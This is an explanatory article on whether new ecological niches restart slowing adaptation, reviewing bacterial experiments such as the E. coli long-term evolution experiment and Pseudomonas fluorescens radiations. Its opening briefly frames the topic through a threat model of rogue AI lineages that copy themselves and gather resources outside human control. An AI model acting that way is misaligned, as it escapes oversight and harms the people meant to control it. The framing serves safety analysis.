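# Do new niches restart adaptation? Ecological diversification in evolving populations, from bacteria to rogue AI

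## Why adaptation slows, and what it would mean for a new niche to restart it

Populations adapt to the conditions they live in through natural selection. Copying errors in the genetic material (mutations) make individuals differ, and the variants that multiply faster take over across generations. When biologists keep a population in unchanging conditions, they commonly see large improvements early on and smaller, slower ones later. According to an old idea in evolutionary biology, such a slowdown can end when part of the population moves into a new niche, for instance by living on a food that the rest don't use. Most of the evidence on this idea comes from bacteria, with some from mathematical models and self-copying computer programs. The idea is also relevant to AI safety, where one scenario involves rogue AI lineages, which are lines of AI copies that run, obtain resources and make further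 copies outside human control. If such lineages improved ever more slowly in one setting, moving into another might or might not speed up their improvement again.

### Fitness, and the experiment that measured it longest

Fitness here means how fast a type multiplies relative to a stated competitor in a stated environment. *Quantifying microbial fitness in high-throughput experiments* (Fink and Manhart, 2026) distinguishes this relative fitness, which predicts how a type's share of a mixed population will change, from absolute fitness, which predicts how the type's own numbers will change. Both are defined only for a particular environment, which includes the other organisms in it.

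The longest series of such measurements comes from the long-term evolution experiment, or LTEE, which the biologist Richard Lenski began in 1988 with twelve populations of the bacterium *Escherichia coli*. Each population grew from a single cell of the same clone, so the twelve began genetically identical except for one harmless marker. The bacteria cannot swap genes, so they could adapt only through new mutations. Every day a researcher moves 0.1 ml of each culture into 9.9 ml of fresh medium, a dilution of 1:100. The cells pause, grow until the glucose runs out, and then sit idle until the next transfer. Each population grows a hundredfold a day, which takes about 6.6 generations (log₂ 100). The laboratory now freezes samples every 500 generations, or 75 days, and can revive them at any time. *Return of the coli* (Barrick, 2025) reports that the populations had reached 82,000 generations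 when the experiment restarted at Michigan State University on 10 September 2025, after a period in Texas.

The flasks contain only 25 micrograms of glucose per millilitre, which limits each population to roughly 500 million cells. Lenski explains in *Revisiting the Design of the Long-Term Evolution Experiment with Escherichia coli* that he kept glucose scarce because dense cultures build up waste products. These can feed some types and poison others, making a type's fitness depend on which other types are in the flask. He hoped that using one scarce food and thin cultures would keep such effects small, so that he could use a single measure of fitness.

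To measure relative fitness, researchers thaw an evolved sample and the ancestor, let both grow for a day under the experiment's conditions, and mix them in a fresh flask. The marker gives the two competitors colonies of different colours, so the researchers can count each type at the start and end of the day. Relative fitness is the growth rate of the evolved type divided by that of the ancestor, so a value of 1 means that both grew equally fast. *The stagnation paradox*, a 2021 article, warns against treating this ratio as a measure of how well a strain grows alone. When grown alone, the evolved populations yield fewer but larger cells than the ancestor.

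### The slowdown

All twelve populations improved quickly at first. Between generations 1,000 and 2,000, their average fitness rose by 0.108 per thousand generations (Lenski and Travisano, *Dynamics of Adaptation and Diversification*, 1995). Between generations 5,000 and 10,000, it rose by only 0.008 per thousand, about a thirteenth of the earlier rate. By generation 10,000, fitness had risen by an average of 0.48, from the ancestor's 1 to 1.48. At that fitness, in a flask that starts with equal numbers of ancestral and evolved cells, the ancestor doubles about five times in a day while the evolved type doubles 7.4 times. The evolved cells then outnumber the ancestral ones by roughly five to one.

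When Lenski and Travisano sampled one population every 100 generations, they found that its fitness at first rose in three steps. Population genetics predicts such steps because a useful mutation starts in one cell among many millions and is too rare to shift average fitness for much of its rise. Once it is common, the average increases quickly. A single jump in fitness is weak evidence that adaptation has restarted, because ordinary selection on new mutations also produces jumps.

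The reason the gains shrank is harder to settle, but it was not a shortage of mutations. Lenski and Travisano estimated that each population had gone through about two billion mutations in 10,000 generations, enough for every possible change of a single DNA letter to have occurred more than a hundred times on average. They concluded that the bacteria had "run out of ways" to become much better adapted to the flask. Either further large improvements did not exist, or they required several mutations together, and bacteria with only some of those mutations were worse off than bacteria with none.

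Later work added two mechanisms, which Lenski (2017) sets out in *What is adaptation by natural selection?*. The first is diminishing returns, meaning that the same beneficial mutation gives a smaller advantage to a cell that is already fit than to a less fit one. The second is competition between lineages that carry different beneficial mutations. Bacteria that do not exchange genes cannot combine mutations from separate cells, so when one lineage takes over, the other's mutation is lost. A simple model with both mechanisms reproduces the slowing curve, but so do other models. *The impact of macroscopic epistasis on long-term evolutionary dynamics* (2014) compared several with the LTEE data and found that a slowing curve alone could hardly distinguish them, even from models in which mutations do not directly alter one another's effects on fitness.

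Whether a new niche would restart adaptation depends on why adaptation slowed. If the population has used up the large improvements in its old niche, a new niche that offers different ones could bring large gains back. If gains shrink because the cells already work well in general, a new niche will bring them back only to the extent that the cells work badly in it.

*Phenotypic and molecular evolution across 10,000 generations in laboratory budding yeast populations* describes an earlier experiment in which baker's yeast, followed for 4,000 generations, showed the same predictable decline in gains as *E. coli*. "Plateau" is a loose word for the later period, because gains become small but can continue. In *Sustained fitness gains and variability in fitness trajectories*, Lenski, Wiser and colleagues (2015) measured a further gain of 5.1% in nine LTEE populations between generations 40,000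 and 60,000, where a curve with a fixed ceiling had predicted 1.3%.

### Niches and coexistence

A niche is the set of resources, places or times that a type exploits. The LTEE flask offers more niches than growth on glucose, because food goes from plentiful to scarce every day and the cells release substances, such as acetate, that other cells can eat. An ecotype is a heritable type that occupies its own niche within a population. Michigan State University's *‘Evolution under a microscope’ going strong at MSU* (2025) reports that Lenski and his colleagues found branches that lived side by side for long periods, including a pair of ecotypes known as L and S, although they had assumed that each beneficial mutation would drive its competitors extinct.

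Ecotypes persist because of trade-offs, where a gain in one niche reduces performance in another. Without them, a cell that was best at everything could displace all the specialists. Specialization alone does not guarantee coexistence, since one specialist may be better overall. Negative frequency dependence protects both types, because each does better when it is rare than when it is common. A rare acetate-eater among many glucose-eaters has plenty of acetate and few rivals for it. As its descendants multiply, they compete with one another for the acetate and the advantage fades.

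Researchers check for this with a test of invasion when rare. They add a few cells of type A to a culture of type B, see whether A's share grows, and then repeat the test with the roles reversed. If both types can invade, neither can easily eliminate the other, and the mixture tends towards an intermediate balance. If only A can invade, it will replace B. Lenski acknowledges that such effects arose in the LTEE despite his low-density cultures. Most of the populations show signs of them for at least part of their history, though the effects are usually small compared with the total gain in fitness over the ancestor.

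Passing the invasion test shows that two types can coexist, but not how fast either improves. Two ecotypes could share a flask for thousands of generations while both adapted as slowly as a population that never split.

### What would count as a restart

The classical expectation is that new niches, opened when the environment changes or a key adaptation evolves, produce both rapid evolution of form and many new species. Lenski and Travisano quote a 1982 statement of this view by Charlesworth and colleagues. They looked in the LTEE for a population that had nearly stopped improving and then entered a new period of rapid change. They found no compelling case in 10,000 generations, but acknowledged that twelve populations might be too few to catch a rare event.

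In two other studies, researchers moved evolved LTEE strains to a different temperature or a different limiting nutrient, and the bacteria began adapting faster. This supports the idea that adaptation slows because organisms become well matched to their environment, not because they lose a general ability to adapt. But the researchers changed the conditions for every cell at once. When a population diversifies on its own, only some of its members move into a new niche, and that niche may be small or partly similar to the old one.

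Discussions of "continued adaptation" often run together three claims that need separate evidence.

In the LTEE, mutations keep accumulating at an almost steady rate while fitness gains decline, as *Dynamics of genetic variation in transcription factors* notes in its re-use of the experiment's genetic data. By generation 20,000, one population had collected about 45 mutations, according to Scientific American's *Evolution details revealed through 21-year E. coli experiment*. Many mutations do nothing useful and spread only because they sit in the same cell as a beneficial one. More mutations don't necessarily mean much more adaptation, as the populations whose DNA repair broke down show most clearly. Lenski and colleagues estimate that point-mutation rates in these populations rose roughly a hundredfold, yet their fitness rose only slightly faster than that of the others. Selection still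 affects which mutations accumulate, however. Lenski's 2017 overview reports that even in later generations, mutations that alter proteins were more than twice as common as expected without selection.

**Fitness keeps rising.** The 5.1% gain after generation 40,000 is evidence of this, but the claim depends on the choice of competitor. Lenski describes a yeast experiment in which natural selection favoured one strain over the ancestor and then a later strain over that one, yet the later strain lost to the ancestor. Tests on one LTEE population found no such reversal, so a gain over a distant competitor can be taken as general improvement in the flask. The same can't be assumed where niches interact, because a newcomer may gain a great deal against its neighbours merely by being rare.

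**Fitness gains speed up again.** Only this is a restart in the strict sense, and it is the hardest of the three to demonstrate. Lenski and colleagues ran more than 1,100 competitions to measure fitness gains between generations 40,000 and 60,000. The average gain was 2.4% in the first half of that span and 2.7% in the second, but given the differences among the nine populations, chance could easily have produced this increase. Late in an experiment, gains are so small that noise can hide even a sizeable proportional change in their rate.

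To see how much a new niche might add, suppose that a population's gains in its old niche halve each period, from 8% to 4%, 2% and then 1%. The next gain there would be 0.5%. Some members then enter a new niche. If nothing they have evolved is useful there, their gains start again at 8% and follow the same sequence. If they already have most of what the new niche demands, perhaps because both niches reward quick uptake of nutrients, their first gain is only 2%, followed by 1% and 0.5%. Both cases count as restarts because the first gain in the new niche is larger than the last gain of 1% in the old one, but an experiment could miss the smaller restart. If the newcomers were so well prepared that they had only 0.5% to gain, there would be no restart, however successful their move.

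The arithmetic implies that large gains after a move partly reflect how badly the newcomers fitted their new niche on arrival, so lineages that fit well from the start will tend to see a smaller restart. It also implies that the halving resumes at once, so each new niche produces only one burst of adaptation. To keep up a fast pace, a lineage would need a succession of new niches, each sufficiently different from the last.

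The 8% gain in the new niche can't meaningfully be added to the 15 or so points already gained in the old one to make a 23% gain, because the two figures come from different comparisons. The first compares growth on one food with that of one competitor, and the second uses another food and usually another competitor. The niches may also differ greatly in size. An 8% improvement on a resource that supports a twentieth of the population's growth changes the population as a whole very little. Under negative frequency dependence, the figures also change as the types become rarer or more common, so there is no fixed quantity to add. Lenski and colleagues judged the standard fitness test inappropriate for the one LTEE population that evolved the ability to eat citrate, and left that population out.

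Even within one flask, the relative size of fitness gains depends on how they are calculated. Fink and Manhart recalculated 928 LTEE competitions in two accepted ways, measuring the advantage per generation of the ancestor or per daily cycle. One competition ranked 261 places lower per generation than per cycle. The long-term trend held under both methods, and a curve without a ceiling fit slightly better than one with a ceiling. Gains in different niches have no common standard of measurement, so comparing a gain of 8% in a new niche with one of 1% in the old gives at best a rough comparison of rates. Researchers can run a stricter test by keeping the measuring environment and the reference competitor fixed, and comparing a lineage that has diversified with one that has not.

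## Pseudomonas fluorescens in still and shaken tubes: open niches, and niches already taken

Lenski designed the LTEE flasks to offer few niches. To find out what extra niches do, Paul Rainey and Michael Travisano at Oxford compared populations that shared an ancestor and a food supply but differed in the number of niches open to them. Their study, published in 1998, used SBW25, a strain of the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens* from the leaf of a sugar beet. According to the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Origin and maintenance of diversity*, Rainey became interested in the 1980s in how readily such bacteria diversify in undisturbed broth. About a decade later, prompted by a visit from Lenski, he came to see this as a miniature adaptive radiation, the rapid splitting of one lineage into several types adapted to different niches. He attributed it to ecological opportunity,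 the presence of unused or poorly used niches.

### One ancestor in two kinds of tube

Rainey and Travisano founded each population from a single "smooth" cell, named after the look of its colonies. Each 25 ml glass tube held 6 ml of rich broth at 28 °C. They left some tubes standing and shook the others. Shaking keeps conditions much the same throughout the broth. In a standing tube, the surface, the liquid and the bottom become different habitats. Every 24 hours the researchers used up three tubes from each group, spread samples on agar plates and classified at least 100 colonies per tube. Colony shape is heritable and happens to match the part of the tube that the cells prefer, so the researchers could quickly tell from the plates which types of cell lived where.

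By the third day the standing tubes contained many colony types, most of which fell into three classes. Smooth cells, which resembled the ancestor, lived in the liquid. "Wrinkly spreaders" formed a mat at the surface, and "fuzzy spreaders" collected at the bottom. This variety lasted until the experiment ended on the tenth day, and the three classes rose and fell in much the same way in every tube. The shaken tubes produced no new colony types.

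The result had two possible explanations that did not involve niches. The standing tubes might have held a series of winners, sampled while each was still replacing the last. In the shaken tubes, useful mutations that do not change colony shape might have spread repeatedly, wiping out any new colony types. Rainey and Travisano therefore grew ten populations in standing tubes for a week, until all were diverse, and used about 40,000 cells from each to start one standing and one shaken culture. Diversity stayed high in the standing cultures over the next two weeks and fell quickly in the shaken ones. When the researchers put shaken cultures back into standing tubes after a week, diversity returned.

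That return is the closest the experiment came to a restart. But Rainey and Travisano counted types and did not measure whether the population's fitness rose faster once the niches were back. A week of shaking is also far too short for adaptation to have reached diminishing returns. Shaking removes structure and supplies more oxygen, so the two treatments differed in more than the number of niches.

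They next tested whether each type could invade when rare. They took 24 wrinkly and 24 fuzzy isolates, each from a different tube, along with the smooth ancestor, and mixed the types in pairs at a ratio of about 100 to 1. After seven days they compared how fast the rare and common types had multiplied. A harmless genetic marker showed which colonies descended from the rare type. Otherwise, they might have counted smooth cells that mutated into wrinkly ones during the week as invaders.

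The rare type invaded in five of the six pairings of smooth, wrinkly and fuzzy cells, with median relative fitness between 1.46 and 2.20. The exception was that rare fuzzy cells failed to invade wrinkly ones. These figures aren't comparable with the LTEE's average of 1.48, because they measure an advantage that depends on being rare.

### Why the surface niche exists

The bacterium needs oxygen. *Adaptive Divergence in Experimental Populations of Pseudomonas fluorescens. V* (Ferguson, Bertels and Rainey, 2013) reports that in a standing tube, the founding cells use up the oxygen in the liquid within the first 12 hours. Air still reaches the surface, but ordinary smooth cells cannot stay there. Wrinkly cells stick firmly to one another and to the glass, forming a mat that holds itself up and gives them oxygen from above and nutrients from below. As they multiply, the mat becomes too heavy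 and sinks, which is one reason the wrinkly type does well when rare and badly when common.

A tube of fresh broth has a surface from the start, but living there brings little advantage until the cells below have used up the oxygen in the broth. The founders therefore help create the niche that their descendants move into, which Koza, Kuśmierska and colleagues describe as ecosystem engineering.

The fuzzy type does not live as Rainey and Travisano had supposed. Ferguson and colleagues were puzzled that a bacterium dependent on oxygen could thrive at the bottom of the tube, where there was almost none, so they filmed it with time-lapse photography. Fuzzy cells first grew at the edge of the surface, in small rafts too flimsy to join into a mat. The rafts sank to the bottom, and new ones formed in their place. Fuzzy and wrinkly cells therefore compete for the same oxygen. In Ferguson and colleagues'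 working model, wrinkly mats dominate for several days and then collapse, fuzzy rafts grow while the surface is open, and wrinkly types later retake it. It took 15 years of work on this very simple system to see that the fuzzy niche depends as much on timing as on place.

### The mutations that open the niche

In *Adaptive divergence in experimental populations of Pseudomonas fluorescens. I* (2002), Spiers, Kahn and colleagues identified a cellulose-like polymer that is necessary but not sufficient for the wrinkly type. Later work showed how a mutation leads to a mat. Cells contain enzymes called diguanylate cyclases, which make a small signalling molecule, cyclic di-GMP. Other parts of the cell normally restrain these enzymes. If a mutation removes that restraint, the enzyme is constantly active, cyclic di-GMP builds up, and the cell overproduces cellulose, which glues cells together into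 a mat.

A single mutation can have such a large effect because the ancestor already carries the genes for making cellulose. The tube was a new environment for *P. fluorescens*, and *A Mechanistic Explanation Linking Adaptive Mutation, Niche Change, and Fitness Advantage* suggests that the large genomes of this group of bacteria, with their many sensory and regulatory elements, may help them colonise new environments.

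In an earlier set of 26 independent wrinkly types, every causal mutation lay in one of three genetic pathways, although the genome contains 39 likely diguanylate cyclase genes. Lind, Farr and Rainey (2015), in *Experimental evolution reveals hidden diversity in evolutionary pathways*, asked whether wrinkly types could evolve without these three pathways. They deleted all three from the smooth ancestor, which did not harm its growth, and started 200 standing tubes with the altered strain. Wrinkly types appeared in 91 of the tubes within six days, whereas the unaltered ancestor produces them in every tube within three days.

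The 91 new types had reached the surface by 13 further routes, ten of which took one mutation and three of which took two or more. When Lind and colleagues rebuilt the single mutations in the original ancestor and introduced the mutants at a ratio of 1 to 100, all of them invaded. Their selection coefficients, which measure how fast an invader gains on its competitor per generation, ranged from 0.28 to 0.59. In direct competition with one of the fittest common wrinkly types, seven of 13 did worse and one did better. The usual routes are common mainly because many mutations can break a check on an enzyme, while few can make an enzyme more active. A rewarding niche can therefore stay empty longer simply because fewer mutations lead to it.

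The fuzzy type has a much narrower genetic basis. Ferguson and colleagues examined 88 typical fuzzy isolates, each from an independent mutation, and all had a damaged copy of the same gene, *fuzY*. The damage alters the cell surface and makes the cells clump.

Large populations make this radiation unusually repeatable. When Rainey and Travisano used tubes a hundred times smaller, diversification was much less predictable, because fewer cells produce fewer mutants.

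All these events happen in the first days after an ancestor enters a tube to which it is poorly adapted. They are strong evidence that open niches cause rapid divergence, and they explain how a lineage can make a large gain by entering one. But they cannot show that diversification speeds up adaptation that has long since slowed, because adaptation had not yet slowed in these populations.

In a longer experiment, described in *Co‐Existence Slows Diversification in Experimental Populations of E. coli and P. fluorescens*, Howells, Sezmis and colleagues (2025) kept *P. fluorescens* in standing tubes for eight weeks, mixing each culture and moving a thousandth of it to fresh broth every week. Every population contained both smooth and wrinkly types after one week and still did at the end. The average wrinkly share rose from 22% to 60%. Many of the smooth cells, but not the wrinkly ones, had acquired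 mutations in a gene for a chemical sensor, which suggests that the smooth cells were adapting separately to life in the liquid. Howells and colleagues did not measure fitness from week to week, so the pace of adaptation in either niche is unknown. Rainey's group has since built a culture system that renews the food without destroying the spatial structure inside the tube, and has given the founding cells genetic barcodes to track lineages over weeks.

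Howells and colleagues also grew *P. fluorescens* together with *E. coli*, and there mutations in a sugar-transfer gene gave *P. fluorescens* an advantage. In two of these populations, wrinkly and smooth cells from the same tube carried different mutations in that gene, and neither version had spread through the whole population. This suggests a drawback of splitting. One successful mutation can spread to everyone in an undivided population, but after a split, an improvement may have to arise separately in each niche, from a smaller number of cells.

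### When another type has arrived first

A niche can exist but already be occupied. In 2007 Fukami, Beaumont and colleagues, in *Immigration history controls diversification in experimental adaptive radiation*, varied when a rival reached the niche. They introduced the smooth ancestor to standing tubes alone or with one ready-made wrinkly type, which they added six hours, one day or four days before or after the ancestor. Each of the seven treatments had three tubes for each of 11 sampling times, 231 tubes in all.

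When grown alone, the smooth ancestor gave rise to a fuzzy type and four distinguishable wrinkly types by the fourth day. It diversified about as much when the ready-made wrinkly cells arrived a day or more after it did, but hardly diversified when they arrived first or only six hours later.

Fukami and colleagues then looked for the cause. The smooth cells could still diversify. After a week in tubes where nothing new had emerged, they produced an average of 4.83 new types when moved alone to fresh broth, compared with 4.67 for the original ancestor. Mutations to the wrinkly type had also occurred. The researchers built a smooth strain in which any such mutation also switched on resistance to an antibiotic, so treating a sample with the antibiotic would reveal even very rare wrinkly cells. Every tube they tested contained several new wrinkly types, at frequencies between one in 10,000 and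 one in a million. Nine out of ten such types could invade a population of smooth cells from that low frequency, so they had remained rare in the tubes because other cells already occupied the surface.

When Fukami and colleagues started all four wrinkly types at equal densities, they did equally well. When one type had a thousandfold head start, it dominated, whichever of the four it was, so the early arrivals did not need to be better competitors. The fuzzy type cannot invade a mostly wrinkly population, but it can invade a mixture of smooth and wrinkly cells, because the smooth cells keep the wrinkly ones in check. An early wrinkly majority therefore kept the fuzzy type out too. The smooth cells' effect also explains how all three types could persist together in the original experiment, even though wrinkly cells beat fuzzy ones in a direct contest.

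The researchers kept the cultures going until day 40, mixing them and transferring a small sample every five days from day 10. The diverse communities gradually lost types, while those with an early wrinkly arrival already had few. By day 30 the treatments no longer differed significantly in diversity. The open niches had produced a burst of new types followed by a decline, so rapid early diversification need not continue.

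In *Niche Occupation Limits Adaptive Radiation in Experimental Microcosms*, Brockhurst, Colegrave and colleagues (2007) varied how many niches were already taken. They collected six smooth, six wrinkly and six fuzzy types from earlier radiations and combined them into resident communities that filled one, two or all three niches. Six other tubes had no residents. They added the smooth ancestor at one cell to every 100 residents and left the tubes standing for three days. The residents needed a vitamin that the ancestor could make, so only the ancestor's descendants grew on plates without it.

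The more niches the residents filled, the fewer new types the ancestor produced. Wrinkly residents had by far the strongest effect. The ancestor produced new wrinkly types in 30 of the 36 communities without a wrinkly resident and in none of the 33 that had one. New fuzzy types were rarer, appearing in seven of the 36 communities without wrinkly residents and in none that had wrinkly or fuzzy residents. Smooth residents had only a slight effect.

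Several residents in one niche blocked the newcomer no more than a single resident did. Because one wrinkly resident could prevent several new wrinkly types from evolving, it lowered the total diversity of the tube. Counting residents and newcomers together, communities that began without residents ended with an average of 5.3 types, while those that began with a single wrinkly resident ended with 2.3.

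Brockhurst and colleagues point out that they observed only the initial burst of diversification, and that their community had no predators or parasites, which might open further niches. The ancestor was also outnumbered a hundred to one at the start. Still, their results agree closely with those of Fukami and colleagues. The reverse also holds in *E. coli*, where a population diversified again after researchers removed one of its ecotypes.

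Rival species have less consistent effects than rival strains. In the mixed cultures of Howells and colleagues, *E. coli* grew from an average of 40% of the community after one week to 87% after eight, yet smooth and wrinkly *P. fluorescens* evolved in every tube. *E. coli* evolved a second type with small colonies in all five populations grown alone, but in none of those grown with *P. fluorescens*. In contrast, *Interspecific Niche Competition Increases Morphological Diversity in Multi-Species Microbial Communities* reports that *P. fluorescens* evolved more colony types when it faced a greater diversity of competing species.

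Timing may account for part of the disagreement. *A Concept Using α‐Niche Evolution Within Bacterial Communities to Direct β‐Niche Evolution* describes work in which competitors at first increased the radiation of *P. fluorescens*, but limited it once they had evolved and occupied niches. Competition favors cells that can move out of a crowded niche, but this promotes diversification only while other niches are open.

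### When the founders have already adapted

The experiments described so far began with an ancestor that had spent little time evolving in the tube. A population on a plateau has been evolving in its niche for a long time, which may affect its ability to leave. For *Adaptation limits diversification of experimental bacterial populations* (2003), Buckling, Wills and Colegrave let *P. fluorescens* evolve in the laboratory, then isolated the most numerous types and allowed each to diversify on its own. The populations became fitter over time, but their ability to diversify fell greatly. Further experiments ruled out the possibilities that the evolved types had become generalists or had lost their underlying capacity to evolve.

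*Evolutionary History, Immigration History, and the Extent of Diversification in Community Assembly* (Knope, Forde and Fukami, 2012) gives two other possible explanations. A well-adapted cell may need to give up much of what makes it successful before it can succeed in another niche, so the intermediate steps leave it worse off. Or its descendants may reach the new niche but fail to compete with their well-adapted parents.

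To illustrate the second possibility, suppose that the ancestor grows at a rate of 1 in the liquid, and a mutant that can live at the surface grows at 1.5. The mutant has a 50% advantage and spreads quickly. After long adaptation, cells in the liquid grow at 1.4. If their improvements are useless at the surface, a new surface mutant still grows at 1.5, but its advantage is only about 7%, so it will spread far more slowly and may be lost. If the improvements help equally in both places, the new mutant keeps the 50% advantage. Adaptation to the liquid therefore makes the move to the surface harder only to the extent that its benefits are specific to the liquid.

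Knope and colleagues tested how prior adaptation interacts with order of arrival. They kept six lineages in standing tubes for 30 days, three with a virus that infects the bacteria. From each lineage they took smooth cells after about 10 generations and after about 100. They then introduced these cells to new tubes alone, a day before a standard competitor, or a day after it, and counted the types the cells produced. All the new tubes contained the virus.

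Cells with a short history of adaptation, and cells that had adapted alongside the virus, diversified more if they arrived before the competitor. Cells that had adapted for 100 generations without the virus diversified little in either order, even though arriving first gave them access to open niches. The virus may have preserved the other long-adapted lineages' ability to diversify by keeping their numbers down, which would have weakened selection for competing in the tube. Knope and colleagues could not establish the mechanism. The size of the effect is also uncertain, because there were only three lineages for each kind of history.

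These two studies come closest to the case of a population whose adaptation has slowed, and they count against the simplest version of the restart idea, in which a population running out of improvements in one niche moves readily into the next. Long adaptation to one niche may reduce the gains still available there and also make it harder to move to another. However, a hundred generations is far fewer than the tens of thousands in the LTEE, and Knope and colleagues counted new types but did not measure how quickly the successful ones improved.

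Moving into one niche can also make it harder to move into another later. Ferguson and colleagues grew 56 fuzzy types in standing tubes to see whether they could evolve into wrinkly ones. All but three produced wrinkly-looking types within four transfers, but most of these built weak mats, because a strong mat requires a working *fuzY* gene. In competition with a standard wrinkly strain, a wrinkly type with a damaged *fuzY* gene had a relative fitness of 0.80, compared with 0.97 for one with the gene intact. To become fully effective at building mats, a fuzzy lineage generally has to repair its *fuzY* mutation first and then acquire a new mutation.

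The breadth of the founder's niche also affects how quickly it diversifies. Casimir Research School's *BN research demonstrates* (2013) describes an experiment in which Bertus Beaumont, Régis Flohr, Carsten Blom and Paul Rainey altered the ecological behaviour of the ancestral bacterium and let the different versions diversify. New types evolved more slowly from founders with a broad niche than from specialists. A likely reason is that a generalist already uses some of the resources a new specialist would depend on, so the specialist has less to gain. By the same reasoning, a versatile lineage should encounter fewer niches that are new to it.

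### A test in compost

*P. fluorescens* normally lives in soil, which is very different from a glass tube of rich broth. *Compost spatial heterogeneity promotes evolutionary diversification of a bacterium* (van Houte, Padfield and colleagues, 2020) therefore compared sterile potting compost with a shaken mixture of compost and water. Intact compost contains many small places with different resources, and mixing it with water evens these out. The researchers kept six populations in each environment for 48 days, moving a third of each culture to fresh material about every six days, which allowed at least 12 generations.

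They then took ten bacteria at random from each population and grew their descendants on a plate with 96 wells, each containing a different food. Total variation in growth did not differ significantly between the two environments, but its pattern did. In populations from intact compost, one strain more often did better on one food and another strain on a different food. Populations from the watery mixture contained more generalists. The varied environment of the intact compost had favoured specialists, as the standing tubes had, although no wrinkly colonies appeared.

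This study also measured fitness by mixing evolved bacteria with an equal number of ancestral ones and comparing the proportions a week later. A fitness of 1 means that the ratio of evolved to ancestral cells stayed the same, and 2 means that it doubled, so these values are not on the same scale as the LTEE's ratios of growth rates. Populations from intact compost had a fitness of 1.90 in compost, enough to raise the share of evolved cells from 50% to about 66%. Populations from the watery mixture had a fitness of 1.36 in their own environment, enough to raise it to about 58%.

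Those two figures come from different environments, but the populations can also be compared within each one. In intact compost, the populations that had evolved there scored 1.90, and those from the watery mixture scored about 1.33. The compost populations scored only 1.17 in the watery mixture, so much of their advantage was specific to intact compost.

The more diverse populations had thus adapted further to their home environment, but van Houte and colleagues caution that diversity may not be the cause. The compost cultures were larger and held about 2.75 times as many bacteria, which would have given them more mutations and made selection more efficient. They were also kept slightly cooler. Beneficial mutations may also be more common in compost than in the watery mixture, whether or not the population splits into specialists. Because the researchers measured fitness only after 48 days,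 they could not tell whether the compost populations had gained fitness steadily or in bursts.

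## Ecotypes that coexisted for thousands of generations in the E. coli long-term experiment

The *Pseudomonas* populations split within days, before their adaptation had time to slow. In the LTEE, at least two of the twelve populations split between about generations 5,000 and 6,000, when average fitness gains had already fallen to a small fraction of their early rate. In both cases the two types then coexisted for thousands of generations. Researchers can use the frozen samples to investigate when a split began, how the two types interacted and whether fitness rose any faster afterwards.

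### Large and small colonies

The best-studied pair lives in a population called Ara−2. (The populations are named for their version of the harmless marker, which is Ara− in six of them and Ara+ in the other six.) According to *Evolution and stability of complex microbial communities driven by trade-offs*, researchers found the pair by accident when some cells from this population grew into large colonies on agar plates and others into small ones. They named the types L and S. In their 2000 paper *Dynamics of a Balanced Polymorphism*, Rozen and Lenski reported that S first became detectable at generation 6,000.

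L grows faster than S on fresh glucose, at a rate of 1.079 per hour compared with 0.896, so L doubles about every 39 minutes and S about every 46. After each daily transfer, L takes a little over four hours to multiply a hundredfold, and in that time the ratio of L to S roughly doubles. If only growth on glucose mattered, S would fall from half of the population to about 1% within a week.

S makes up the loss later in the day. *E. coli* cells that grow quickly on glucose release some of the carbon as acetate. According to *Quantifying the local adaptive landscape of a nascent bacterial community*, S specialises in using this acetate and in surviving the stationary phase, the hours after the glucose runs out. S therefore does best when it is rare and has little competition for the acetate. Rozen and Lenski found that mixtures of the two types converged on about 61% S within 20 days, or roughly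 130 generations.

In the evolving population, the balance was much less steady. Over 14,000 generations the share of S ranged from about 10% to 85%. Both observations make sense if L and S kept evolving, as a simple model shows. Let *p* be the share of S, and suppose that its advantage over L falls in a straight line as it becomes more common:

advantage of S = *a* − *bp*

The mixture settles where the advantage is zero, at *p* = *a*/*b*. If *a* is 6.1% and *b* is 10%, S settles at 61%. Now suppose L acquires a mutation that makes it 3% fitter at every frequency. This lowers *a* to 3.1%, and S settles at 31%. If S then gains 5%, *a* rises to 8.1% and S settles at 81%. But if L gains so much fitness that *a* drops below zero, S has no advantage even when rare, and dies out. These figures are invented, but Maddamsetti, Lenski and Barrick use the same reasoning to explain the history of another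 LTEE population in *Adaptation, Clonal Interference, and Frequency-Dependent Interactions in a Long-Term Evolution Experiment*.

In this model, two ecotypes coexist only while neither gains a lead too large for frequency dependence to offset. The model also implies that a contest between L and S cannot measure how fast the two are improving, because they are equally fit at the balance point by definition, whether both have gained 10% since the split or neither has gained anything. The large swings in the share of S suggest that the two types kept adapting, but the swings reflect only the difference between them.

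Colony counts alone could not rule out that S had repeatedly died out and evolved again from L. This would matter for the restart idea, because each new S would begin poorly adapted to its niche and could still improve greatly, while a single old lineage would already have made most of those improvements. In *Long-term experimental evolution in Escherichia coli. XIII*, researchers therefore set out to reconstruct the family tree of L and S using insertion sequences, pieces of DNA that move or copy themselves to new places in the genome and leave patterns that descendants inherit. Genetic evidence favours one long coexistence. *Quantifying the local adaptive landscape* describes L and S as lineages that have persisted since they first split and have diverged in their genes, gene activity and metabolism.

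A cell that combined L's fast growth with S's performance after the glucose ran out could have displaced both ecotypes. *Coexisting ecotypes in long-term evolution emerged from interacting trade-offs* reports that no such type took over in more than 14,000 generations. Each ecotype kept its main characteristics as it evolved.

The second niche seems easy to reach. When researchers isolated one ecotype and let it evolve without the other, it split into two again. Ecotypes taken from communities sampled more than 30,000 generations apart did so in similar ways, so long specialisation had not prevented them from diversifying. By contrast, Buckling and colleagues found that *P. fluorescens* populations diversified much less after they had adapted to the laboratory.

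### Lasting clades in most of the twelve populations

Other populations show interactions like the one in Ara−2. In 1997 Elena and Lenski reported that types had an advantage when rare in six LTEE populations. Such competition experiments detect an interaction at one moment, but showing whether the same two lineages persist requires a genetic record covering the whole experiment.

In 2017, Good, McDonald and colleagues reported sequencing whole populations across 60,000 generations. Sequencing machines read DNA in short fragments, so the data show what share of cells carry each mutation but usually not which mutations occur together in one cell. The researchers therefore used a hidden Markov model, a statistical method that infers unobserved states from a series of observations. It sorted mutations into those that the whole population shared and those that belonged to one of two clades. A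 clade is all the descendants of one ancestor, which can be identified by the mutations they share.

This analysis found two clades that coexisted for a long time in nine of the twelve populations. *Quantifying the local adaptive landscape* gives a duration of tens of thousands of generations for all nine, while Li and Barton (2024), in *Correlated Allele Frequency Changes Reveal Clonal Structure and Selection*, give a more cautious figure of over 10,000 generations in some populations. New mutations kept taking over within each clade, much faster than mutations took over a whole population.

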